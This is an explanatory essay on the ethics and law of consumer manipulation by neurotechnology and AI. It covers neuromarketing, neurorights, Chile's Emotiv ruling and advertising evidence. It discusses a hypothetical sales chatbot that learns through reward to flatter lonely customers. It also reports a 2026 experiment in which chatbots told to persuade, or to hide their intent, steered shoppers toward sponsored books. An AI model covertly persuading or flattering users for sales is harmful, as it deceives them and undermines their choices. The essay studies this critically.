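# Should the law restrict neurotechnology and AI that manipulate consumers?

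## The technologies in dispute and what counts as manipulation

Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter activity in the brain and the wider nervous system. For a long time hospitals and laboratories were the main users, but marketers now test advertisements with some of these devices, and electronics firms sell others to the public as headbands and earbuds. Shops have also begun using conversational AI to recommend products to individual buyers. Some legal scholars and ethicists want new limits on these tools where they manipulate consumers. Marketers and some scientists think the tools are less powerful than their reputation suggests, and some lawyers think existing law already covers the abuses.

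The dispute is hard to argue about in general because it covers several different technologies. A brain scanner in a test laboratory, a headset worn by a customer, a soundtrack played in a bedroom and a chatbot in a web shop have little in common technically. They also differ in whom the company measures, whom it influences and who has agreed to what, so a rule written for one can miss the others. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology treats several of them separately. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the recommendation asks states for specific rules on marketing research that uses brain measurements, a ban on neural data in manipulative recommender systems, and a separate ban on neurotechnology for marketing during sleep.

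### Four practices

Neuromarketing is the use of brain and body measurements, usually from paid volunteers, to test or improve marketing. Its best-known tools are electroencephalography (EEG), which detects the electrical signals of neurons through sensors on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow associated with neural activity. Eye tracking, heart-rate monitoring and facial-expression analysis are borderline methods because they do not record the brain. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind* (2026) explains that UNESCO calls their results indirect neural data because companies can infer mental states from them.

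Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, described a typical test in a 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council. Volunteers watch a series of advertisements and say which they like. The recording often shows a different response from the one they report, and its time stamps show when their attention dropped or they became bored. The company then recuts the advertisement until it gets the response it wants, regardless of what the volunteers said. The volunteers have given informed consent to the study, but the public that later sees the advertisement has not. People don't consent to seeing billboards either, and Farahany finds current neuromarketing not very different from marketing that societies have long allowed.

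In consumer neurotechnology, the customer wears the sensor. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, said in a press release that it had counted 153 firms in this market and 118 that make medical devices. Most consumer products use EEG, which picks up broad states such as fatigue, attention, frustration and boredom through a few sensors on the scalp, but does not transcribe thoughts. Those states could still interest sellers, and companies can pass the data on. Farahany told the Carnegie Council that the Chinese company Entertech, which sells a headband called Flowtime, had agreed to sell large sets of brain data to another firm.

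The company measures the wearer but may eventually influence either the wearer or someone else. The wearer has usually accepted some terms, but it is unclear how much that acceptance means. Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) read the policies of 30 companies for *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a Neurorights Foundation report, and found that 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Only 13 mentioned neural data, and eight had no relevant privacy policy that a customer could read before buying.

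Other tools act on the nervous system, or on a person who is asleep. *Consumer neurotech at CES 2026* (neurotechdigest, 2026) reported that sleep headbands that modulate brainwaves were on show at a January 2026 electronics fair. Advertisers have so far tried something simpler, dream incubation, which presents sounds, images or prompts before or during sleep to affect what the sleeper dreams. The idea goes back to ancient Egypt. *Inside your dreamscape*, by Haar Horowitz, Stickgold and Zadra, describes a modern version, a wearable device named Dormio that two of them helped to develop. It prompts the user to think about a topic, tracks the onset of sleep with three sensors, wakes the user after a set time with a slight sound, and records a spoken dream report. In one experiment, researchers prompted 25 people to think about a tree and woke them 67 times in all, and 45 of the reports included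 trees.

The brewer Molson Coors borrowed the technique in 2021. A rival's exclusive contract kept Molson Coors from advertising its beer during the Super Bowl broadcast, so it announced a commercial that people would see only in their dreams. In the announcement, *Coors Light and Coors Seltzer Are Creating the First Big Game Ad*, the company promised to "shape and compel your subconscious". MediaPost's *Coors Says It Will Help You Dream Ad It Can't Show You* reports that participants were to watch a 90-second film three times and then sleep with a soundscape playing for eight hours. The company offered free drinks as an incentive.

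Sources differ on whether these people consented. Moutinho, in *Are advertisers coming for your dreams?*, a 2021 report for *Science*, wrote of "willing consumers' dreams". The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold told the *Guardian* that the participants were "naive to what's being done to them", a remark repeated in Dazed's *Advertisers are now trying to hijack our dreams to sell us things*. Both descriptions could be right, because people knew they were signing up for a beer advertisement, but most of them probably did not know what sleep research has found about suggestion. Stickgold and his co-authors concede that nobody can yet use the method to steer buyers reliably at scale. They worry about a successor that involves less consent, such as a bedside speaker that plays advertising overnight without its owner's knowledge.

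The Coors campaign needed only a film and a soundtrack, not recordings of anyone's brain, so a law about neural data would not have covered it.

The same is true of most AI persuasion, the use of an AI system, usually a conversational one, to change what a person believes or chooses. Instead of a sensor, the company uses the buyer's questions, hesitations and purchase history. It measures and influences the same person, often within the same minute, and can change the message with each reply, whereas an advertisement tested on volunteers' brains goes out to everyone in the same form. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, cites research in which the language model GPT-3 wrote more persuasive messages when a human operator matched them to the target's profile. He expected later systems to build the profile and write the message without an operator. The buyer has agreed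 to talk to a shop's assistant, but it is doubtful that this includes agreeing to let the assistant work out which approach the buyer is worst at resisting.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Consent alone cannot settle these cases, because manipulation can undermine consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that medical ethicists widely accept this but agree far less about which influences are manipulative. Manipulation is often roughly defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. This definition fits the standard examples, such as guilt-tripping someone into a donation, but not others. People who trust a reliable source also skip conscious deliberation, as Klenk points out, yet nobody thinks they are victims of manipulation. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative even when the target reasons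 as usual.

Probably the most influential alternative is Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's 2019 account of manipulation as hidden influence. Under their definition, quoted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also explains why manipulation is wrong, since a person who does not know about an influence can neither consent to it nor resist it.

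Klenk gives two counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. In the first, an estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home, and the buyers know what the agent is doing. In the second, a subscription service makes cancelling so tedious that customers give up, even though they can see what is happening to them. This is a dark pattern (an interface design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make) known as the roach motel. If both cases are manipulation, then manipulation does not have to be hidden. Klenk also objects to the definition's practical consequences. If manipulation ends once the target can see it, the obvious remedy is to train consumers to be more alert, which shifts the burden from the company to its customers.

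Ienca (2023), in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, keeps hiddenness as one of four requirements for manipulation. The influence must be intentional, its process must lack transparency, its outcome must be asymmetric (roughly, the influencer gains at the target's expense), and it must violate the target's autonomy. He uses the term "digital manipulation" for digital influence that someone has intentionally designed to bypass reason and to produce such an asymmetry between the person the data are about and either the data processor or a third party who benefits.

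Despite the new term, Ienca writes that manipulation through AI is "not qualitatively different" from manipulation between people. But automated and opaque systems may get past people's defences more often, which could make manipulation both more likely and more severe. He also describes digital manipulation as a violation of cognitive liberty, the right to self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. On his account, manipulation by a salesman and by a sales algorithm can be the same wrong, so the case for a law that singles out the algorithm must depend on how much more the algorithm can do. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ among the four practices.

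Klenk requires neither hiddenness nor intent to deceive. In his view, a manipulator aims at some effect on another person and chooses a means because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to that person. He first called this carelessness, in *(Online) manipulation*, and later indifference, because manipulators often plan with great care. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* gives Shakespeare's Iago as an example. Iago schemes at every step but cares about Othello's reasons only because they make Othello act. Klenk compares this indifference with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Unlike a liar, who wants the listener to believe something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what they say is true.

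The account concerns why a particular means of influence was used, so it also applies where nobody had a plan. In Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk returns to the hard-to-cancel subscription. The design's function is to lock customers in, and that function explains why the design is there, whatever any particular designer intended.

### A chatbot that learns to flatter

The accounts differ most clearly over cases like the following. A clothing shop trains its chatbot only to complete sales. The chatbot varies its replies, and those that lead to a purchase earn a higher reward, so it learns to produce more of them. Some customers write at length late at night about things other than clothes, and compliments and warm questions about their day sell them more coats than information about coats does. After enough training, the chatbot flatters lonely customers. Nobody at the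 shop told it to flatter them, and perhaps nobody there has read the conversations.

Nothing in this is exotic. For Carroll and colleagues, an incentive for a behaviour exists whenever the behaviour raises the reward that a system receives in training, and the designers need not have thought of it. A longer horizon makes things worse, since one message cannot make a customer dependent and a system that optimises over months of conversation might. (An incentive is no guarantee. With too little data or training the chatbot may never discover that flattery pays.)

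The hidden-influence account does not count this case as manipulation, because its definition requires intent and the shop did not intend to exploit anyone's loneliness. Whether the influence is covert is less clear. The customer can see the compliments and may well know that a machine wrote them, but she does not know that they are there because they sell. The answer depends on whether the words themselves must be hidden or only the reason for them. If hiding the reason is enough, a notice on the screen saying that the assistant aims to maximise sales might remove the covertness and leave the flattery just as effective.

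Ienca's conditions also do not count the chatbot as manipulative, for a similar reason. The outcome is asymmetric, because the shop gains and the customer buys coats she did not want. The process is opaque to her, and there is a fair argument that it violates her autonomy. But the chatbot does not meet the intentionality requirement. One could argue that the shop's intention to sell is enough, though Ienca's wording makes this hard to defend. The technology has to be intentionally designed to bypass reason, and this chatbot's designers only asked for sales.

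On Klenk's account, the chatbot is clearly manipulating the customer. It flatters her because flattery sells coats, and the flattery doesn't help her judge whether to buy one. He suggests checking this by asking what the system would have said to her if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Presumably it would have mentioned the fabric, the returns policy, and the similar coat she bought last month. The gap between that reply and the actual one is evidence of indifference to revealing reasons, and an investigator could look for it in the logs without knowing what anyone at the company was thinking.

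Defenders of the intent condition can respond in two ways. First, they can look for intent in the system itself. Carroll and colleagues review definitions under which a system intends a result if, roughly, it had alternatives, could foresee that its action would cause the result, and stood to benefit according to its own objective. The chatbot might qualify, but proving foresight would require examining its internal model of customers, which is usually implicit and hard to access. Second, they can weaken the condition. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues also cite, requires only that a manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about the means. A shop that trains a system on sales alone and never checks how it sells seems to fit that description well.

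Whether the law requires intent or only carelessness makes a practical difference. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre has suggested, in a proposal discussed in the 2025 paper *Enslaving Minds*, that "any technology designed to manipulate" how people think or feel should be impermissible. If "designed" requires intent, the flattering chatbot is lawful because nobody meant it to manipulate. Worse, a strict intent condition favours companies that don't check what their chatbots do, since a manager who reads the logs and leaves the chatbot running has arguably begun to intend the flattery. A carelessness condition removes that advantage by making the failure to check part of the fault. It fits well with a duty to take precautions before release, which Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* recommends for companies whose algorithms may manipulate without anyone intending it.

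The carelessness criterion is so broad that it seems to count a good deal of ordinary advertising as manipulation. For example, a brewer puts a mountain stream in a beer commercial because streams sell beer, but the stream gives the viewer no information about the beer. Klenk sees a version of the problem himself, since generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by definition, which would not help anyone tell good uses from bad. He is also open to the view that manipulation counts against an act without always making it wrong. That view may be enough for a philosopher, but a legislator who wants to stop the chatbot and leave the beer commercial alone has to add something to the definition, such as a threshold of harm or a list of protected vulnerabilities.

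## The case for new rights over the mind, and the legal objections

Legislators can also start by asking what rights consumers have over their own minds. The neurorights movement, a loose group of ethicists, lawyers and neuroscientists, takes this approach. Its members want the law to protect the brain and mind explicitly, through new human rights or new interpretations of existing ones.

### What the proponents want

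The word "neuroright" dates from 2017, when Ienca and Andorno, two scholars in Switzerland, proposed four such rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. They argue that human rights have always arisen in response to recurring threats to basic interests, and they cite genetics as a precedent. As access to genetic data grew, a 1997 universal declaration on the human genome recognised a new right not to know one's own genetic information. Ienca and Andorno expect neurotechnology to prompt similar additions. They grant that interrogators, hypnotists and polygraph operators probed minds before brain scanners existed. But they claim that newer devices differ in degree, because the older methods were unreliable and mostly worked through speech or pulse, while the newer ones can access neural activity directly.

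In their version, cognitive liberty is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy covers brain recordings and the activity that produces them, including signals a person cannot consciously control. Mental integrity protects people from harmful alteration of their neural processes, and psychological continuity protects their identity and habitual preferences from changes others make without their consent.

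Under the strict test for mental integrity, an action is a threat only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Advertisements and a sales chatbot's compliments do not meet the first condition because they reach the brain through the eyes and ears.

Ienca and Andorno deal with neuromarketing under the right to psychological continuity, because that right can be violated without harm. Their example is the company Neurofocus, which tested showing people images for less than 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, to make them prefer one item to another. They cite the consumer advocate Jeff Chester, who said that lawmakers had not regulated advertising to adults because adults have defences against it, and that this should change if advertisers now design ads to bypass those defences.

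This covers much less of neuromarketing than it seems to. Brain tests usually lead to a recut advertisement, which viewers see in full. A subliminal image changes a viewer's brain only in the sense that any picture does, and it differs from other pictures because the viewer cannot notice it. A right that prohibits subliminal images therefore restates the hidden-influence account of manipulation. The recut advertisement would probably be lawful under all four rights, provided that the test volunteers had consented.

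Nita Farahany argues for a right to cognitive liberty, but she is not among those who want to restrict neuromarketing. She defines the right more broadly than Ienca and Andorno do. In Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), she describes it as a right to access and change one's own brain as well as a safeguard against others doing so. It combines self-determination, mental privacy and freedom of thought. The law may balance mental privacy against other interests, while freedom of thought is absolute but covers only what a person is thinking or picturing.

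In 2023 she told the Carnegie Council that neuromarketing as companies now practise it violates neither freedom of thought nor mental privacy, though it can feel uncomfortable and someone could later misuse it. She doubts that there is a separate unconscious mind for advertisers to reach, since unnoticed cues affect people all day. She also thinks the technique generally aims to give people more of what they want.

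She objects to marketing to people in suggestible sleep states without their full consent. She imagines a watch that detects when its wearer is half awake and prompts a bedside speaker to play a soundscape. She does not object if the wearer has set this up to treat a traumatic memory, but she finds it deeply troubling if a company does it to sell something or to shift the wearer's politics. Her objection depends on consent and the person's state, so it could apply even if the company recorded no brain activity.

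Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist, did most to bring the idea of neurorights to politicians. According to *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021), Yuste and Sara Goering coordinated a 2017 *Nature* paper by 25 researchers that called for neurorights in international treaties, and Yuste's advocacy then led to the Neurorights Initiative at Columbia University. The Initiative proposed five rights: to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. The right to free will comes closest to addressing consumer manipulation, but its text mentions only "unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". It therefore does not cover a shopping chatbot that flatters customers, because a chatbot is not a neurotechnology.

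### Whether existing rights are enough

Christoph Bublitz of the University of Hamburg, the sharpest legal critic of these proposals, had himself argued for a right to mental self-determination. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) disputes the Initiative's claim that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cannot deal with neurotechnology because nobody foresaw it in 1948. He agrees that nobody did, but argues that drafters make human rights abstract so that courts can apply them to unforeseen cases, and that many treaties are "living documents" that courts reinterpret as circumstances change. He thinks anyone who wants a new right should first show where the existing ones fail, and that the Initiative did not do this.

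Bublitz also worries about rights inflation. If every important interest becomes a human right, the label loses its force. New rights also have drawbacks. They take decisions away from elected majorities, and strict protection of neural data could obstruct useful medical research. He asks the campaigners to stop lobbying.

Ienca and Andorno had anticipated the inflation objection. They cite criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston, under which a new right must reflect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing law, be able to attract wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. They think their four rights pass. Bublitz applied the same criteria to the Initiative's five and failed every one. (These are different lists, so both could be right, though mental privacy is on each.)

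The disagreement about mental privacy is more specific. Ienca and Andorno say that privacy law was built for "external" information about people, whereas a brain recording is hard to separate from the brain activity that produced it. Bublitz replies that the 1890 article that launched the modern right to privacy already referred to a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". By contrast, *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* reports that the Neurorights Foundation analysed seven human rights treaties and found too little protection for brain data.

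Proponents have moderated their position over time. By 2021 Ienca had accepted that the simplest default is to treat neurorights as developments of existing rights, and to make any supposedly new right pass a test first. He has since called himself agnostic. Farahany calls cognitive liberty a fundamental human right, but would secure much of it by expanding how courts read privacy and freedom of thought. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025), the advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council also leans towards existing rights. The committee did conclude that neurotechnologies affect human rights "in a unique manner". It asked UN treaty bodies to write new guidance on interpreting existing rights, with mental and bodily integrity as a priority.

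I think the critics have won the argument about labels, but Bublitz himself concedes that the law's protection against manipulation may be unsystematic and have loopholes. He thinks everyone already agrees that people should not be manipulated, and that lawyers need a theory of what manipulation is. They would therefore have to define manipulation whether they relied on a new right or an existing one.

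### Whether "mental integrity" is too vague

Mental integrity has the firmest basis in existing law of the rights in this debate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists it explicitly, and the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of the right to private life. But the court has decided few cases on it, and has not yet said how severe an interference must be to have the "sufficiently adverse" effects it requires. The threshold for physical interference is low, and even a cheek swab taken without consent meets it.

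The strict test that Ienca and Andorno propose would make the right more precise, but Ligthart rejects two of its three conditions: direct access to the brain and harm. Requiring direct access would narrow the right, because the European court already applies it to threats and defamation, which work through words. Requiring harm would make the right too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. Hearing from a loved one that you are a disappointment can be devastating, but few people think the law should forbid saying it. Secretly running a weak current through your brain to make you happier might do you no harm, yet it looks like a clear violation.

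Ligthart would ask instead whether the interference is significant. The philosophers Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg compare this to interference with the body. Waving a hand near your arm may stir the hairs on it, but the effect is too slight to infringe your bodily integrity. One objection is that "significant" is also vague, and could cover the news, schooling and every effective advertisement.

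Ligthart has several replies. Courts manage well enough with open terms such as "private life", which the European Court of Human Rights says nobody can define exhaustively. Human rights mainly bind states and seldom govern dealings between private parties. People who knowingly expose themselves to advertising or conversation usually consent to its influence, at least implicitly. A state may still justify an infringement that is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

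These replies work as a defence of the right, but the right would still do little for shoppers. If it mainly binds states, a customer cannot normally use it against a shop, and a legislature would have to write a separate rule. The point about consent would also excuse most advertising, though not a subliminal image or a speaker that plays adverts to someone asleep. The flattering chatbot is a harder case because it is unclear whether its influence counts as hidden. The word "significant" is also too vague to be much help to a company deciding, before release, whether its chatbot is lawful, though this is less of a problem for a judge who hears one case at a time.

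### Brain data or inferences about the mind

Another dispute concerns what should trigger legal protection. Many neurorights proposals protect data because it comes from the nervous system. Bublitz asks what makes such data special compared with search histories, bank records or the movements stored on a phone. He suspects neuroexceptionalism, the assumption that anything to do with the brain must be different in kind. He would simply add neural data to the sensitive categories in the EU's data protection law where it isn't already covered.

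In *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, Farahany also says that biometric data from any source deserve stronger protection when someone uses them to infer a person's mental state. Such a rule would cover data from a camera that reads faces as well as data from an EEG headband.

Two decent arguments support treating the brain as a special source of data. First, people can choose what to type or say, but they have much less control over what an electrode picks up. Second, a recording may reveal more in ten years than it does now, so someone who agrees to one today cannot know what they are agreeing to disclose. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, compare such recordings with stored human tissue, which hospitals collected when nobody could identify the donor from the sample alone.

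Both arguments support strict rules on collecting and keeping brain recordings, but they do little for people whom a company influences without such recordings, as is normal in AI persuasion. A rule based on the data's source also needs a settled definition of brain data. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* notes that many regulatory discussions use the term without defining it, while others disagree on whether it includes brain structure. A rule based on inferences, however, would have to specify which inferences matter and what the seller may not do with them, because taken literally it covers any shop assistant, human or automated, who notices that a customer is in a hurry.

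### What the movement has won

Chile has gone furthest toward establishing new rights over the mind. Senator Guido Girardi brought in Yuste to advise on a constitutional amendment, which won unanimous support in parliament in December 2020 and became law in 2021. It requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and psychological integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate their use on people, with particular care for brain activity and the information drawn from it. The reference to psychological integrity could support limits on influence as well as on data. But *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* reports that the bill to define neurodata and limit its commercial use has stalled, and describes the amendment as normative guidance rather than working regulation.

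Girardi then brought the first case himself. He had bought an Insight, an EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv. To use it properly, he had to open an account and accept the company's terms. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and because he had a free licence, he could not export them without paying for a better account. Emotiv also kept brain data for research after users closed their accounts. Girardi complained that others might hack, sell or reuse his data, or trace it back to him. Emotiv answered that he had given express consent and could withdraw it, and that anonymised research data fell outside Chile's data protection law.

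The Supreme Court ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023. According to Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, the court reasoned that research on people's data requires specific consent that states the purpose, and that a company cannot infer this consent from a customer's acceptance of a headset's terms. Anonymising the data did not remove the need for consent. *Mental privacy* reports that the court unanimously ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data.

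The judgment was probably the first in the world on neural data, and the court took consent more seriously than the headset industry has. But the judgment barely addresses manipulation. Girardi complained about what might happen to his data, and did not allege that Emotiv had used them to change what he bought. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues note that the court did not directly discuss consumer law. They also criticise it for mixing up privacy and psychological integrity without making clear which protects neurodata. They suggest that using neurodata to target customers could count as an aggressive commercial practice under EU law, but no party asked the Chilean judges to decide that.

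American states have taken a more modest approach. Colorado, California and Montana have added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect, and by mid-2025 legislators in several other states were considering similar bills. These laws govern what a company does with the data but do not restrict how it persuades consumers. The MIND Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Schumer and two colleagues introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and report on gaps in the law, but would not itself ban any commercial use.

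California went further in 2026, but for workers rather than consumers. *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a bill, AB 1883, to stop employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotional states. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reported on 5 October that the state had enacted limits on neural data collection at work. A ban on inferring emotions is close to the kind of rule Farahany wants, since it depends on what the employer is trying to find out. But the governor vetoed a ban on selling consumers' sensitive information, such as location and biometric data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

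International bodies have mostly produced principles. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology. The standard is aimed largely at industry and includes provisions on mental privacy and cognitive liberty. The Council of Europe set out to examine whether existing human rights are sufficient. The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report concerns justice systems and has little relevance to retail.

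The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, addresses influence more directly. In its September 2026 statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group asks governments to look beyond data protection to the whole system of devices, models and business practices. It is concerned about systems that repeatedly read a user's mental state and adjust what they do in response. It acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed.

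UNESCO's 2025 recommendation addresses marketing most directly, but it does not bind states. The bans it proposes on manipulative recommender systems and on marketing during sleep apply only where a company uses neural data or neurotechnology. The first ban would not cover a recommender that uses only purchase history, and the second might well not cover the Coors campaign.

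## How strongly these tools can steer a purchase

All of these proposals assume that the tools influence buyers enough to be worth restricting. The companies that sell neuromarketing are unreliable sources on this, because they tell clients that it is powerful and critics that it is harmless.

### The industry's two accounts

The Neuromarketing Science and Business Association (NMSBA), the industry's trade body, claims in its introduction for newcomers, *What is Neuromarketing?*, that most thoughts are subconscious and that consumers don't choose rationally. It says neuromarketers "understand and shape how consumers feel, think, and act".

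The NMSBA is more modest in its *Code of Ethics*, which forbids members to exaggerate their findings beyond what scientists accept. Volunteers must understand a study before they consent, and a company may not use their participation to sell them something. No article protects the shoppers who see the resulting advertisements. Nagel (2012), announcing the code for the association, said its aims were to restore public confidence in neuromarketers, protect the privacy of volunteers, and protect the companies that buy the research.

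That omission makes sense if shoppers face no special risk, as others in the trade believe. Conick writes in *What Are the Ethics of Neuromarketing?*, an article for the American Marketing Association, that the technique probably can't "push the buy button" in customers' brains. The vendor iMotions agrees in *The Brain's Buy Button Is a Myth*, which describes dozens of small influences on a purchase, such as attention, arousal and memory, none decisive alone. The company also says exaggerated claims have damaged the field's credibility.

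There is a decent scientific argument behind this. The shopper is not in the scanner, so at best the company knows that a purchase has become somewhat more likely. The brain's reward regions do respond more strongly to things a person values, but it doesn't follow that an advertiser can turn up the response and so produce the desire. And ordinary marketing also affects people in ways they don't notice, so lack of awareness can't be what makes neuromarketing special. (The argument fails if a shop starts measuring the individual customer, which is why it says little about headsets.)

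Marketers have also overstated this kind of power before. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised snack sales at a cinema by flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen for a fraction of a second. The claim alarmed the public and interested advertisers, but five years later he admitted that he had faked the study, according to Scientific American's *A Short History of the Rise, Fall and Rise of Subliminal Messaging*. Researchers who tested the idea over the next three decades mostly found no effect. In one test, flashing "Hershey's Chocolate" during a lecture made no difference to whether students bought the company's products over ten days. A 2006 experiment did find that people who had seen a flashed image of Lipton Ice Tea were more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. The evidence that subliminal images work, which is what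 worries Ienca and Andorno, is therefore fairly weak.

The industry's two accounts contradict each other in their strongest forms, but weaker versions are compatible. For example, a national advertiser would pay well for a test that wins over one extra buyer in every hundred people, even though the other ninety-nine would notice nothing.

### Forecasting which advertisement sells

Predicting which advertisement will sell is different from controlling a buyer. A film studio that scans volunteers' brains to learn which of two trailers will do better still can't make a particular person buy a ticket. But it can drop the weaker trailer, and an industry that keeps doing this will end up with somewhat more effective advertising. How much more effective depends on how well the scans predict sales and how much difference any advertisement makes.

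Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) ran a well-known early test of the forecasts. An industry foundation and its corporate sponsors funded it and supplied the advertisements and sales data. The researchers measured volunteers' responses to 30-second television commercials in six ways, from questionnaires to EEG and fMRI. They compared the responses with each commercial's elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when a company advertises 1% more. Questionnaires explained about 65% of the variation in elasticity, and adding fMRI raised the figure to 87%. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, was the strongest predictor among the brain and body measures. Still, one of the researchers, Bryan Bollinger, said in *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success* (Duke's Fuqua School of Business) that how much people said they liked an advertisement was the best single explanation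 of its success.

A much larger analysis gives a more modest picture. Cooper, Coronel and colleagues' *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025) pooled raw data from 16 fMRI studies, with 572 participants and 739 messages ranging from product advertisements to health campaigns. Brain activity added information about how the wider public responded, beyond what the scanned participants said. Dolan's *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication* (2026) reports a small population-level effect of d = 0.22. As a rough guide, if two groups of messages differed by that much, a random message from the better group would beat a random one from the worse group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were equally effective.

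Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) suggest in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* that scans help because brain activity generalizes to other people better than choices do. They used data from 37 volunteers who had considered crowdfunding projects in a scanner to forecast which projects 2,956 people online would fund. The volunteers' own choices explained about 10% of the variation between projects, and their brain activity explained about 25%. In a similar experiment with 40 volunteers and online videos, choices explained almost nothing and brain activity explained about 22%. The brain-based forecasts also held up when the online crowd differed from the volunteers in age, income and similar traits, while the forecasts from choices got worse.

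One proposed explanation for why neuroforecasting works is that people share a quick emotional response to an option, then each add considerations of their own before choosing. The brain scan picks up the shared response. If this is right, neuroforecasting works because it leaves out what is peculiar to any one customer, so it is a bad way to find one customer's weaknesses.

None of these studies shows that a company can use a scan to build a more persuasive advertisement. The pooled results are correlations, and the researchers told Dolan that they still want experiments testing whether messages designed to activate these regions work better. The recutting that Farahany described is based on the assumption that they do.

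How strongly these tools can steer a purchase also depends on how much any advertisement affects sales. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. Companies tend to advertise where and when they expect to sell more, so simply comparing sales at different levels of advertising would overstate the effect. To avoid this, the study used the way stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy most of it in bulk and well in advance, so the exact timing and the amount in each local market are partly accidental.

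The median elasticity was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. For two thirds of the brands the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, and for more than 80% the marginal week of advertising cost more than it earned. Earlier reviews of published studies reported average elasticities above 0.15. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that journals favoured large effects. They note that randomised experiments on 141 brands in the 1980s found an average of only 0.05 for established products.

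Suppose that brain testing doubled the median brand's elasticity, which is far more than the forecasting studies give reason to expect. Doubling the advertising would then raise sales by 2% instead of 1%. That could be worth a lot to the brand, but it is far from mind control. However, these are averages for groceries and similar goods. A small average could hide a large effect on a few people, who might be the ones a legislator most wants to protect.

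### A chatbot that recommends books

A chatbot talks to one customer at a time, so it can use the differences between people that a brain test averages away. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews plenty of earlier evidence that language models can persuade. Models have written messages in favour of vaccination, argued people out of conspiracy theories and influenced voters, often as well as human persuaders or better. But in most of these experiments, people were asked about their opinions afterwards, and the few experiments on consumer choice used two options or an artificial setting.

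Salvi and colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to real shopping. In January and February 2026, they recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, which they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and a participant unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

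The researchers tested five versions of the shop, with about 400 participants in each. The first was a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The second was a chatbot that also put them first but described every book neutrally, and the third was a chatbot told to persuade people to choose them. The fourth added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the persuading chatbot, and in the fifth that chatbot was told to hide what it was doing. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

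| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and little came from the conversation itself. The neutral chatbot did slightly better than the search page, but the difference could be chance. Compared with the search page, the chatbot told to persuade redirected the choices of about 39 in every 100 participants. The five models did not differ significantly. The headline comparison, a near tripling, makes the chatbot look a bit more effective than it was, because the search page had no measurable effect.

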